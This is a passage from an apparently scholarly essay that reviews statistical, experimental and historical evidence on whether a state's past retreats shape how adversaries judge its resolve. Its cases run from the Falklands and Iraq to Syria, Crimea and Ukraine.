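The sign reverses for every tie except trade, an exception Fearon calls an anomaly. Most of these correlations are weak, and those in the left-hand column come from only 24 cases. But in a fuller model, he found that threats were significantly less likely to succeed when the defender was allied with the state it was protecting.

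He also compares two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used warships to press Venezuela to pay its debts, expecting that the United States would probably not resist. When President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, though it was far from clear that he would have gone to war. In July 1914 German leaders had accepted a serious risk of war with Russia before they backed Austria against Serbia. Russian mobilisation did not stop them, although it was a more convincing sign of willingness to fight than Roosevelt's fleet had been.

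This helps explain why historians and statisticians disagreed about the same events. Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successful threats in the 58 cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only about ten cases as real tests of deterrence, and at most two as successes. Fearon argues that because Lebow and Stein required a credible threat, they kept the cases in which the challengers were hardest to stop.

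Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo avoid much of this problem by studying whether disputes begin. Their results can therefore be consistent with Fearon's, which showed no effect in the crises Huth studied. A retreat could attract many opportunistic challengers that give up when they meet resistance. A study of crisis outcomes might then find that the retreat did not hurt the defender, or even that it helped.

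### Retreats by states that were already weak

Studying the start of disputes still leaves some selection effects, because a state can yield only after someone has challenged it. By Fearon's reasoning, opportunistic challengers pick opponents they already expect to yield, so a state may attract challenges before and after it yields for the same reason.

An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that nobody learns anything from a retreat, but that one fifth of states are soft targets for reasons that foreign governments can see and researchers cannot. Soft states are challenged in 10 percent of years and yield to 80 percent of challenges. Other states are challenged in 2 percent of years and yield to 10 percent of challenges.

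About 91 percent of the states that yielded last year will be soft, compared with 19 percent of the rest. The chance of a challenge this year is therefore about 9.3 percent for states that yielded and 3.5 percent for the rest. States that yielded are more than two and a half times as likely to be challenged, even though reputation plays no part. That ratio is close to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's first estimate.

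Their later tests would correct for much of this. Soft states in the example are in five times as many disputes as other states, so the control for past activity would reduce the difference. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also ran a version with fixed effects, which compares each pair of states with itself at other times. A state that is always a soft target has the same disadvantage in every year, so this comparison cancels it out. Past yielding still predicted new challenges, although this test leaves out every pair that never had a dispute.

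Neither test fully accounts for weakness that lasts several years and then passes. Any government that knew how weak the Russian army was, for example, had a reason to press Russia both before and after its retreat over Bosnia in 1909. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for capabilities with an index of population, economic and military strength, which can easily miss poor training, low stocks of ammunition or a disorganised command.

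A retreat can also reveal a weakness that other governments had not known about. They would then be learning about the state's power, rather than its resolve, from its past conduct. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that victories might similarly give a state a reputation for strength as well as for resolve.

The territorial result is some evidence against the general explanation that states are challenged after yielding because they look weak. If a retreat mainly revealed a weak army, yielding on any issue should invite territorial challenges, but only yielding over territory clearly did so. This fits better with the view that observers learn how much a state cares about a particular kind of issue. Power could still matter, because a state that gives up land may also lose a defensible border, and its other neighbours can exploit that.

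### Whether the study measured reputation at all

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define reputation as what other governments perceive, but measure how earlier disputes ended. She thinks they have shown only that states that are good at winning disputes are less likely to end up in new ones. She argues that accepting their interpretation means believing that all governments draw the same conclusions from a dispute, whether it was a war or an argument about fishing rights, and apply them in the same way years later. She calls their findings "invalid" in a blog post, *The Credibility Myth Revisited*.

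She is right that the data don't record what any government believed, but that makes the findings harder to interpret, not invalid. Her description also fits the result for victors better than the main result, which concerns states that gave in without fighting. The findings can hold even if observers disagree. If some governments see a retreat as weakness and others see it as prudence, the average effect will be smaller than if they had all seen weakness, which makes a doubling harder to find.

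Pfundstein Chamberlain also argues that "resolve" covers three things: willingness to start military action, willingness to bear losses once fighting begins, and willingness to inflict violence on an opponent. In Libya in 2011, the United States was ready to bomb but not to send ground troops. A state that yields without using force has shown reluctance to start fighting in that dispute, but it may have shown little about how much it would endure if attacked.

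Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo published their own War on the Rocks essay eight days before hers, so it does not answer these points directly, but their research design addresses some of them. They studied only retreats and victories because they thought most observers would interpret those outcomes the same way. They also predicted that a retreat would matter more in similar disputes, and found that it did. That pattern is predicted by a theory in which past conduct changes estimates of interest, but not obviously by one in which some states are simply good at winning.

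This evidence is indirect and doesn't show what challengers were thinking. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's theory also predicts that challengers demand more from states with a bad record, but this evidence can't show whether they did. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say this prediction can't be tested statistically, because nobody can observe what the challenger would have demanded if the target had behaved differently.

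These results are also hard for a government to use when deciding whether to yield. The states with a good reputation in the data are the ones that fought and won, and a government can't choose that outcome in advance. It can only choose between retreating, which carries a higher risk of new challenges, and fighting a war that it may lose.

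## What observers look at when they judge resolve

Counts of disputes show how often states that yield face new challenges, but not what the challengers believed. Experiments can examine such beliefs more directly. Researchers describe a dispute, vary the facts about a country, and ask people whether it will stand firm. They can then see whether a past retreat changes the answer when the country's power and stake in the dispute stay the same.

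### Past behaviour against power and stakes

Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, made the most direct comparison. In January 2015 they showed 2,009 American adults pairs of unnamed countries in a dispute and asked which country would stand firm. They randomly assigned each country's characteristics, including its military power, its stake in the dispute, its type of government and its behaviour in earlier crises.

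This method, a conjoint experiment, separates characteristics that usually go together. A real country with a powerful army often has large interests abroad and a history of getting its way, so it is hard to tell which of these impresses observers. When the characteristics are assigned at random, countries with powerful armies have, on average, the same stakes and records as countries with weak ones. If respondents picked the powerful countries 58 percent of the time and the weak ones 42 percent, the 16-point difference would be the effect of military power alone.

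| Characteristic | Change in the perceived chance of standing firm |
|---|---|
| Powerful military | +16.4 points |
| High stakes | +14.8 points |
| Past retreat under the same leader | −11.1 points |
| Past retreat under a different leader | −9.1 points |

Press would expect power and stakes to matter most, and they did. He would also expect a past retreat to make no difference to people who already knew a country's power and stakes, but it lowered their estimates of its resolve by about ten points. If the effects add up, a powerful military and high stakes raise the estimate by 31 points, and having backed down lowers it by 11. Respondents would still expect that country to stand firm more often than a weak country with little at stake.

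Respondents in this experiment already knew how much each country had at stake, yet they still counted a retreat against the country that made it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's theory does not require this result, because it holds that past conduct works mainly by changing estimates of a state's interests. An observer who had to guess the stakes might learn more from a retreat than these respondents did.

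The sizes of these effects depend partly on the descriptions the experiment used. If the two armies had been closer in strength, military power would probably have mattered less, and a more humiliating retreat might have mattered more. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that past behaviour matters than that it matters two thirds as much as military power.

A retreat had more than four fifths as much effect when a different leader had been responsible for it. This fits Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that the risk of a challenge stays higher after a retreat even when a new leader takes over.

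Respondents also thought democracies less resolute than autocracies. Some political scientists had predicted the opposite, because voters can punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. A later experiment by Renshon and colleagues (2023) also found that citizens of the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea saw democracies as less resolute, as summarised in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026). A democracy may therefore look less resolute than an autocracy with an identical record.

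### The country's record and the leader's

If a reputation belongs to the leader, a country can get rid of a bad one by changing its leader. If it belongs to the country, the next government inherits it. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, designed two experiments to separate these possibilities. They measured reputation as the difference between two estimates:

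θ = P(firm now | firm before) − P(firm now | backed down before).

If a different leader was in power before, any difference must reflect the country's reputation. If the difference is larger when the same leader was in power, the extra amount reflects the leader's own reputation.

In the first experiment, in August 2014, 1,804 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Depending on the version, Country A had either stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with B, under its present leader or the previous one. Its leader had either complete control over foreign policy or very little, and its forces were stronger than, weaker than or about equal to B's.

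Participants who read that Country A had backed down put its chance of standing firm now at 35 percent on average, compared with 80 percent among those who read that it had stood firm. Country A's record had about the same effect whichever country was stronger.

The second experiment, in February 2015, replaced the unnamed countries with the United States and Iran. In a scenario based on a Brookings Institution war game, Iran has left talks on its nuclear programme and blamed the United States for covert activities, including a bombing at a nuclear facility. Terrorists backed by Iran have killed American tourists and nuclear scientists in another country, and the United States has blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Participants estimated how likely Iran was to back down.

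| | Countries A and B | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of standing firm after past retreats | 35% | 32% |
| Perceived chance after past firmness | 80% | 66% |
| Extra effect if the same leader was in power but had little influence | 16 points | 5 points |
| Extra effect if the same leader was in power and had great influence | 24 points | 11 points |

In both experiments, the leader's own record mattered more when the leader had more control over foreign policy. Renshon and colleagues argue that this is sensible, because the record of a leader who decides little is a poor guide to what the country will do. They also found that real officials had asked similar questions. In 1956, when the Soviet government was denouncing Stalin, American officials wondered whether his successors hoped to gain respectability abroad by breaking with the past.

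In the Iranian case, the overall effect is more certain than how it divides between country and leader. Renshon and colleagues report that Iran's record made a difference of 38 points even when its leader had changed, and a larger difference when the leader was the same. Those results are hard to reconcile with an overall difference of 34 points.

The effect of past behaviour in these experiments was three or four times as large as in the conjoint study. Participants in the first experiment had only a few facts to go on, including how Country A had behaved in its last two disputes with the same opponent. The Iranian scenario had much more detail, and the effect there was smaller, though still large.

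Renshon and colleagues compared countries that had stood firm with countries that had backed down, but did not include countries with no record. The 45-point difference could therefore come from firmness raising people's estimates, retreat lowering them, or both. The result is evidence against Press's theory, but less clearly against Mercer's, which allows for reputations for firmness.

### What people choose to find out

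Danielle Lupton's doctoral thesis, *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve* (2014), reports that participants following a dispute with another state were more likely to seek out and prioritise information about its leader than about the state itself. The dispute ran through a summit, negotiations and a crisis. At each stage, participants could look up the leader's statements or behaviour, or facts about the state, such as its military strength and its interest in the dispute.

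But in Debs and colleagues' roundtable on Lupton's later book, Kathleen Powers points out that nearly 87 percent of participants looked up the leader's statements at the first stage, while only 60 percent looked up the leader's behaviour at the second stage and 45 percent at the third. Powers objects that the measured effect of behaviour therefore applies only to participants who chose to look it up.

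This matters for the other experiments too, because their participants were given the country's record without asking for it. Suppose a past retreat lowers estimates by 11 points among people who know about it, as in the conjoint study, but only 45 percent find out. The average estimate then falls by only about five points. Governments have staff to look up a country's record, but they also have far more information to attend to.

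Lupton found that early impressions last. A leader who began with firm statements kept some credit for them later, even after sending mixed signals. Lupton also argues that leaders who talk tough and then back down acquire a reputation for irresolution, and advises new leaders against bombast. Brian Blankenship, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks the experiment only partly supports this advice. Participants thought worse of leaders who backed down, but the experiment found no clear extra penalty for bluffing, since participants rated leaders who backed down after making firm statements above those who backed down without having made any.

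A second experiment tested what happens when a new leader takes office. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a chapter of Lupton's book, reports that only two facts about the situation, the state's reputation and its interest in the dispute, consistently affected how participants judged the new leader. Lupton concludes that a state's reputation creates expectations about a new leader, but that the leader's own words and actions matter more.

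Renshon and colleagues found the opposite, that the country's reputation had a larger effect than the leader's. This may be partly because they asked whether a country would back down, while Lupton asked how tough and determined a leader was. People asked to judge a leader have an obvious reason to focus on what that leader has said and done. Both sets of experiments still suggest that a new leader inherits part of the country's reputation and can change it.

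### How China's neighbours judge China

Using hypothetical countries called A and B in an experiment keeps respondents' feelings about real countries from affecting their answers, but it also makes the experiment less realistic. In August 2022 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan despite Chinese threats. Afterwards China fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea and rehearsed a blockade. Many foreign observers concluded that China was willing to use force over Taiwan, while others concluded that it would not carry out its threats.

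Chubb and colleagues studied whether people's feelings about a country affect how they judge its resolve. Between April and September 2022, they surveyed 13,051 people in Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. Respondents imagined a fatal accident involving their own country's personnel and China's in a disputed area. In the scenario, China demands to arrest the other side's commander and privately threatens economic punishment and, if necessary, military force.

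On average, respondents saw a 64 percent chance that China would use force, the same chance that it would impose serious economic punishment, and a 47 percent chance that it would eventually back down if their country refused. These estimates varied with what respondents thought of China's army and how they felt about China.

| Respondents | Chance China will use force | Chance China will back down |
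|---|---|---|
| Consider China's military strong | 65.5% | 46.7% |
| Do not consider it strong | 59.8% | 50.0% |
| Feel cold towards China | 68.1% | 41.1% |
| Feel neutral | 60.5% | 46.7% |
| Feel warm | 61.3% | 55.1% |

After controlling for other factors, each extra point on a seven-point scale of China's military power was associated with a 1.85-point increase in the perceived chance that China would use force. Each ten-degree drop on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards China was associated with a 1.35-point increase. Across the full range of each scale, the difference is about 11 points for military power and 13.5 for warmth.

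Stakes also seemed to matter. Australia, New Zealand and Singapore claim no territory or resources in the South China Sea, where their scenarios took place, so China had more at stake there than they did. Their citizens' estimates of how likely China was to use force were 3.7 points higher, other things being equal.

China's past behaviour did not have the expected effect on respondents' estimates. China has used force or seized territory in disputes with India, Vietnam and the Philippines, but respondents in those countries were no more likely than others to expect it to use force. New Zealanders gave the highest estimate, at 69 percent, and Indians the lowest, at 58 percent. China also has a long record of economic punishment and has fought no large war for decades, yet respondents thought economic punishment and the use of force were about equally likely.

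This is a weaker test than the experiments. It compares three countries with eight others that differ from them in many ways, and China's largest attacks on India and Vietnam took place decades ago. The estimated effect of having been a target was −2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so the data are compatible with effects from about −7.5 to +3 points. The test also concerns a record of using force, so it provides little evidence of how people would judge a country that had backed down. Still, it is a useful warning, because respondents had to recall China's record themselves and their answers showed no sign that they had used it.

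The survey cannot show whether disliking China makes people think it resolute or thinking it resolute makes them dislike it. Chubb and colleagues argue that, either way, a government may succeed in looking resolute mainly to people who already dislike it, and doing so may strengthen their opposition to compromise. Jervis's spiral model describes a similar danger.

People's general attitudes also affect what they think will damage their own country's reputation. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (Brutger and Kertzer, 2018) found that hawks worried about looking inconsistent, while doves worried just as much about looking belligerent. The same decision to stay out of a war might therefore seem damaging to hawks and prudent to doves.

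### From citizens to governments

Almost all of these respondents were ordinary citizens, who had no access to secret information and would not suffer if they were wrong. Renshon and colleagues think their results probably apply to leaders too, and may understate the effect. Leaders know more about foreign affairs than the public and have more practice judging opponents. If drawing conclusions from past behaviour is rational, leaders should do it at least as well as the public does.

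They cite Press's view that leaders reason more carefully when the stakes are high, though Press used it to explain why leaders ignore an opponent's record. The disagreement is about how much a record adds to what a government already knows. A citizen who has read one page about Country A knows little else about it, while a government with satellite photographs of an opponent's army and reports from inside its ministries may learn much less from a past retreat. Renshon and colleagues acknowledge that elite knowledge might crowd out conclusions about reputation.

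There has been little direct comparison of how elites and citizens judge resolve. Kertzer and colleagues repeated part of their study with Israeli elite decision makers. Like the American public, the Israelis thought democracies less resolute than autocracies. The two groups also agreed in how they interpreted costly signals, which are actions such as mobilising troops that an irresolute state would be reluctant to take. This is some evidence that elites and citizens reason alike, but neither point of agreement concerns past retreats, which are what Press and his critics disagree about.

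The Israelis also disagreed among themselves. According to Chubb and colleagues, the weight they gave a costly signal depended partly on how much they believed in using military force. The American public had shown no comparable differences. A government's view of an opponent may therefore depend on which of its members make the judgment.

Governments also usually discuss such questions in groups. Chubb and colleagues cite Wayne and co-authors (2025), who found that groups tend to rate an adversary's resolve higher than individuals do. If cabinets do the same, surveys of individuals may overstate how irresolute an opponent will look to a foreign government. The finding does not show whether discussion makes people pay more or less attention to an opponent's past retreats.

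Lupton also examined whether a real leader judged opponents as the participants in her experiments did. She used translated Soviet documents to trace what Khrushchev thought of Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. In her account, Eisenhower soon earned a reputation for resolve. Kennedy made strong statements about Berlin, but after his indecision during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961, Khrushchev thought he was irresolute. Kennedy expected to correct this impression at their summit in Vienna that June, but his firm words there and his later actions persuaded Khrushchev that he was not resolute.

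Powers suggests another reading of the Soviet evidence, in which Khrushchev may have already formed a view of the United States and looked for confirmation. When Eisenhower seemed passive at a summit in Geneva, Khrushchev paid attention to the toughness of Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Khrushchev also stressed Eisenhower's firmness over Taiwan but seemed to ignore his restraint over Iraq. If Powers is right, past behaviour influenced Khrushchev, but he gave more weight to behaviour that fit the view he already held.

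Jennifer Spindel, a third reviewer, thinks Lupton's book shows quite persuasively that leaders and the public judge resolve the same way. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one Soviet leader's views of two presidents. An earlier study by Snyder and Diesing, which Renshon and colleagues quote, found "massive evidence" that leaders believe others judge their resolve by their past behaviour, but little evidence that leaders judge their opponents this way.

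Keren Yarhi-Milo's archival research suggests that different parts of a government also look at different evidence. Her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary* examines how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She studied intentions, meaning what a state wants to do, rather than resolve, meaning what it would suffer to do it. But to judge either, a government has to interpret its opponent's behaviour.

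She found that intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to track. Political leaders relied more on vivid information, especially their own impressions of the other leader, and on behaviour that fitted what they already believed. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain thought Hitler could be trusted to keep his word, while British intelligence focused on German rearmament. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his mind about the Soviet Union, while American intelligence kept concentrating on Soviet forces.

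A survey respondent weighs an opponent's army, interests and record together. In the governments Yarhi-Milo studied, the analysts who counted weapons and the leader who had met the opponent used different evidence and could reach different conclusions. A past retreat might sway a leader but barely appear in an intelligence estimate, so its effect on policy would depend partly on whose judgment prevailed.

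## Whether a retreat in one place emboldens adversaries elsewhere

Warnings about lost credibility usually involve a different adversary in a different region, as when critics say that restraint in the Middle East will tempt Russia in Europe. The statistics on disputes suggest that third parties do react to a retreat, but they can't show why any particular government acted. For that we need evidence of what its leaders thought, preferably from what they said in private before they decided. Historians disagree even about the Soviet Union. Hopf found that Soviet leaders learned little about American resolve from American defeats in the Third World. *Revisiting Reputation* cites a 1992 book by John Orme, who argued that in several cases Soviet leaders did conclude from earlier American restraint that the United States lacked resolve.

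### The Falklands, 1982

The invasion of the Falklands is the best single example supporting the view that retreats embolden adversaries elsewhere. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, said he had predicted how Britain would respond in the South Atlantic from its retreats in Egypt and southern Africa, the first of them 26 years earlier. His government acted on that prediction and lost the war that followed.

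Costa Méndez read Suez selectively. British and French troops landed in Egypt in 1956 and left under American pressure. Another minister might have concluded that Britain would send an expedition far from home, and that the expedition's success would depend on Washington.

It is also unclear when Costa Méndez gave this explanation. *Revisiting Reputation* says that Argentines discussed Britain's past conduct before the invasion, but its account of his view comes from a book chapter published in 2003. If he gave the explanation after the war, he had a reason to make his mistake look like a sensible inference.

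Two documents from the war help to fill the gap. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Vernon Walters (1982), an American ambassador-at-large, recorded a meeting in Washington on 8 May with a retired Argentine general named Sánchez Mason. The general said Costa Méndez had promised the armed forces that Britain would not fight for the islands, and had claimed to know the British well enough to be sure. This account supports the claim that Costa Méndez, the foreign minister, expected no war, but it does not mention Suez or Rhodesia. It is also second-hand and hostile. Sánchez Mason said he came on behalf of a former president whom the junta's leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, had helped to oust, and he called Costa Méndez the biggest liar in Argentina.

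Galtieri gave a different reason for the same expectation. On 2 June 1982, Oriana Fallaci asked him about the illusion that Britain would not react (*Entrevista de la periodista italiana Oriana Fallaci al general Leopoldo Fortunato Galtieri*, 1982). He replied that a British response had seemed possible but never probable. He could not see why a country in the heart of Europe should care so much about distant Atlantic islands that served no national interest.

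Galtieri's answer fits Press's current calculus theory because it is about interests and doesn't refer to the past. Costa Méndez's explanation fits the past actions theory, yet both men were explaining the same decision. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect this when a record of retreats has already shaped a government's view of its opponent's interests. The two men may also have reached the same conclusion separately, with Galtieri relying on geography.

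### What the force cuts and the distance add

The best-dated evidence of what Argentines thought is their reaction to Britain's decision to withdraw HMS *Endurance*, an ice-patrol vessel and the only regular Royal Navy presence near the islands. In June 1981 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, warned the defence secretary that Argentina would interpret any reduction in that presence as a sign that Britain was less willing to defend the islands. The government announced the ship's withdrawal anyway. In July Argentine newspapers reported that Britain was "abandoning the protection of the Falkland Islands". In September British intelligence reported a view among Argentine diplomats that the decision was a deliberate political gesture, not simply a way to save money.

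The ship had little military value, so its loss mattered mostly as evidence of how much Britain cared. Planned cuts to the surface fleet, including the sale of the aircraft carrier *Invincible*, affected Britain's ability to fight as well.

Britain also had a record in the same dispute. In 1976 Argentina established a presence on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island in the region, and Britain responded weakly. The following year, during a period of tension, Britain secretly sent warships to the South Atlantic. If Argentina never learned of the ships, they could not have improved Britain's reputation with Argentina.

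Argentina also had reason to be confident because the islands were weakly defended and far from Britain. They had a garrison of 42 lightly armed marines, and surface ships would need about 20 days to reach them from Britain. According to *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* (Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, 2001), Argentina had doubled its military spending in real terms between 1972 and 1981, while British spending had barely changed. In the war itself, Argentina had 216 fixed-wing aircraft to Britain's 55, and 12,150 ground troops to Britain's 9,500, though the British troops were better trained. Just before the invasion, Britain's defence ministry believed that the islands could not be retaken.

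Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen therefore think that Argentina had a reasonable chance of winning, even against a determined Britain. They argue that the junta invaded when it did because it feared that British warships would arrive first. It had originally planned to invade in July, and then in May. British cuts would have made the invasion easier later in the year. If the junta had thought that Britain would give way under any circumstances, it would have had little reason to hurry. It seems instead to have believed that Britain might defend the islands but would probably not fight to get them back.

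The junta's troubles at home explain less than many accounts suggest. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen report that the junta decided on 6 January to invade if talks in February produced nothing. The invasion force sailed on 28 March, two days before the police broke up a large labour demonstration in Buenos Aires, so the demonstration can't have caused the decision to prepare for it. Other historians still think the wish for a popular success at home contributed.

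A mistaken view of British resolve explains the landing better than it explains the war. President Reagan telephoned Galtieri on the night of 1 April and told him Britain would fight. The British task force then took weeks to arrive, so Argentina had most of a month to correct its mistake, but it stayed. Costa Méndez later said, in an interview that appears in MercoPress' *Falklands war a mistake bombing raid reversed withdrawal decision* (2007), that the invasion was "meant only to force negotiations". He claimed that Galtieri decided on 30 April to withdraw, then changed his mind when British aircraft bombed the airport at Stanley the next day. If that is true, Argentina was relying on Britain to bargain, as Costa Méndez thought Britain had done elsewhere. But by 1983 anyone involved in the decision had good reason to say he had never wanted a war.

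Past conduct probably contributed to the invasion, but nobody can say how much, because the earlier retreats, the naval cuts and the distance all pointed to the same conclusion.

### Saddam Hussein and American casualties

Saddam Hussein's view of the United States is better documented, because in 2003 American forces captured recordings and transcripts of his private meetings. Harvey and Mitton cite Iraqi records from 1990 and 1991 in which he described Americans as unwilling to accept casualties. According to the Iraqi transcript of a July 1990 meeting, before invading Kuwait he told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle.

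Saddam's evidence included the withdrawal of American marines from Lebanon a few months after a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add that he thought Iran highly resolute because of what it had endured in its eight-year war with Iraq, although he had a lower opinion of its military skill. He judged both the United States and Iran by how they had acted when attacked, and he distinguished their resolve from their ability.

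This is strong evidence that Saddam used past conduct to judge resolve, but weaker evidence that the retreat from Lebanon caused the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq was deeply in debt after its war with Iran, and it accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil by producing too much. Kuwait was rich, close and almost defenceless. Saddam may have already wanted to invade and used the example of Lebanon to reassure himself.

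The belief may also have been partly correct and still have misled him. Suppose a state counts every thousand deaths among its troops as a loss of 10 and expects a gain of 54 from a war. It will stay out if it expects 10,000 deaths, a loss of 100, but it will fight if its commanders find a way to win with 500 deaths, a loss of 5. In 1991 the United States bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before it sent in its army, and it lost about 150 people in combat, so the war did not show whether Americans would have accepted thousands of deaths.

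After 1991 Saddam had more direct evidence of how the United States might act against Iraq. The American-led coalition had stopped short of Baghdad, and in 1998 the United States and Britain punished Iraq with four days of air strikes but no ground attack. Harvey and Mitton write that in 2003 he again expected air strikes without an invasion or, failing that, an invasion that would not reach Baghdad.

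Pfundstein Chamberlain draws a different lesson from the same episode. She points out in War on the Rocks that Saddam believed the United States would attack and chose to resist anyway. She argues that carrying out more threats with air power would not have made him back down, and might even have confirmed his belief that Americans preferred to fight from the air.

### Bosnia and Kosovo

Harvey and Mitton see a similar pattern in the Balkans. In late August 1995 NATO began bombing Bosnian Serb forces and made three demands. The Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, accepted two of them but refused to move his heavy weapons away from Sarajevo. NATO had paused the bombing on 1 September and resumed it four days later. On 14 September the Serb leaders agreed, and within a week they had removed about 250 heavy weapons. Harvey and Mitton argue that Mladić held out at first because NATO had backed down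 or stopped early so often before. But they quote nothing from him to support this, and a commander who thinks only about present power might also give way once the bombing becomes heavy enough.

More evidence is available on Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. In late 1998 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned him that NATO would bomb Yugoslavia unless he accepted a settlement over Kosovo. Milošević answered, "I'm sure that the bombing will be very polite." The following March he told Germany's foreign minister that he, unlike Western governments, could stand a lot of death.

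These remarks, from the months before the bombing, show that Milošević doubted NATO's endurance, but not why. Harvey and Mitton attribute his doubts partly to NATO's limited campaign in Bosnia and its many lapsed deadlines, though the scholars they quote say only that he was "likely" to have taken Bosnia into account. The inference is plausible because the same alliance was making similar threats to Serb leaders only three years later. NATO then bombed for 78 days, mostly from heights at which its pilots were safe, and Milošević gave in. Like Saddam, he had planned to exploit his opponents' fear of casualties but found few opportunities to inflict any.

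### Syria, 2013

President Obama gave his red-line warning to Syria in August 2012. According to Harvey and Mitton, Syrian forces then carried out eleven smaller chemical attacks without an American military response. On 21 August 2013 they killed about 1,400 people with sarin near Damascus. Obama prepared air strikes and asked Congress to authorise them. After Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by surrendering its chemical weapons, Russia took up the idea and the Syrian government agreed. Syria handed over the last of its declared stockpile in June 2014, and the United States never carried out the strikes.

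Harvey and Mitton think the 2013 Syrian chemical weapons crisis was a success for American coercion, though many people remember it as the moment when Obama failed to enforce his red line. They think reputation affected Syrian behaviour twice. First, the lack of response to smaller chemical attacks encouraged President Bashar al-Assad to go further. Then the American record in Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Libya persuaded him to give up his chemical weapons. Kerry had promised an "unbelievably small" strike, but Kosovo had shown that a limited air campaign could last for months. They argue that a theory based on power and interests would have predicted that the threat would fail, because the United States had few interests in Syria.

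That last step is doubtful. A threat that carries little risk for the country making it can be credible even when little is at stake, and the United States could launch cruise missiles from warships at almost no risk to its own forces. Assad was also fighting a civil war, in which even a short bombing campaign might have helped his enemies. He could have reached the same decision based on the ships in the eastern Mediterranean alone.

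Harvey and Mitton also use Bosnia to support opposite conclusions. They say that Milošević learned from the 1995 campaign that American bombing would be limited, and that the same campaign helped convince Assad that it might not be. Both men could have drawn these lessons, since Kosovo and Iraq came in between. But a theory that doesn't specify in advance which lesson an adversary will learn can explain any outcome. Harvey and Mitton acknowledge this problem, writing that different "recipes" could otherwise account for any case after the fact.

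Harvey and Mitton mostly infer what Syrian and Russian leaders were thinking. They write, for example, that Russian officials "no doubt" told Assad about the domestic pressure on Obama to act. Gregory Miller, who teaches at the US Air Force's staff college and thinks that reputations matter, reviewed their book. His main complaint was that it had too little evidence of what foreign leaders thought of the United States. He also rejected their view that Obama's reputation grew, noting that Syria went on using chemical weapons and that Russia followed its diplomatic victory there by invading Crimea.

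### Crimea, 2014

Russian troops seized Crimea from Ukraine six months after the sarin attack. Critics of Obama said his restraint in Syria had emboldened President Vladimir Putin. The order of events is consistent with that claim, but nobody has produced a Russian document or private remark that links Crimea to Syria.

Pfundstein Chamberlain opens her essay in War on the Rocks with a denial from Fyodor Lukyanov, editor of the journal Russia in Global Affairs. He told the journalist Julia Ioffe it was "totally clear" that the two crises had nothing to do with each other, and he thought it senseless to apply such reasoning to a nuclear superpower. Lukyanov knows Russian foreign policy well, but he did not make the decision, and a Russian commentator would hardly want to suggest that Putin had waited for a sign of American weakness. His denial carries some weight only because there is so little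 evidence that the crises were linked.

Pfundstein Chamberlain argues more broadly that American threats since the Cold War have failed more often than not, even though the United States carried out every one she studied. If always following through does not make threats work, she reasons, one lapse is unlikely to explain an invasion elsewhere. But her cases concern whether states gave in to American demands, while Putin was deciding whether to start a conflict, which is where Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect reputation to matter most.

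Events in Ukraine explain the timing of Russia's seizure of Crimea better than events in Syria do. Protests drove Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, from Kyiv in February 2014, and Russia risked losing its influence over the country and perhaps its naval base at Sevastopol. In a documentary broadcast the following year, Putin dated his decision to take Crimea to the night after Yanukovych fled, though he was justifying himself in public, which is reason for caution about his account. Russia also already had thousands of troops in Crimea, and the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine.

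If Putin did look at how the United States had acted in the past, Georgia was a closer example than Syria. Georgia was another former Soviet republic that hoped to join NATO, and the United States did not intervene militarily when Russia fought a short war with it in August 2008. That war also shows that Russia was willing to attack a neighbour before Obama had drawn any red line.

### Afghanistan, 2021, and Ukraine, 2022

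The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving, and Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine six months later. In this case a senior Russian official did connect the two countries. Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, told the newspaper Izvestia within days of Kabul's fall that Washington would one day forget its supporters in Kyiv as well.

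Patrushev was close to Putin, and he spoke before the invasion, so his remark is better evidence than anything on record about Syria and Crimea. But he spoke in public, to an audience that included Ukrainians whom he wanted to discourage, so he would have had reason to say it whether or not he believed it. The records of Putin's own deliberations remain closed.

The timing is ambiguous. Russia had already massed a large force near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, before Kabul fell and before President Biden announced a final date for the withdrawal. That suggests Moscow's interest in attacking did not depend on events in Afghanistan. But the United States had agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to leave, so Russian leaders had long known a withdrawal was likely.

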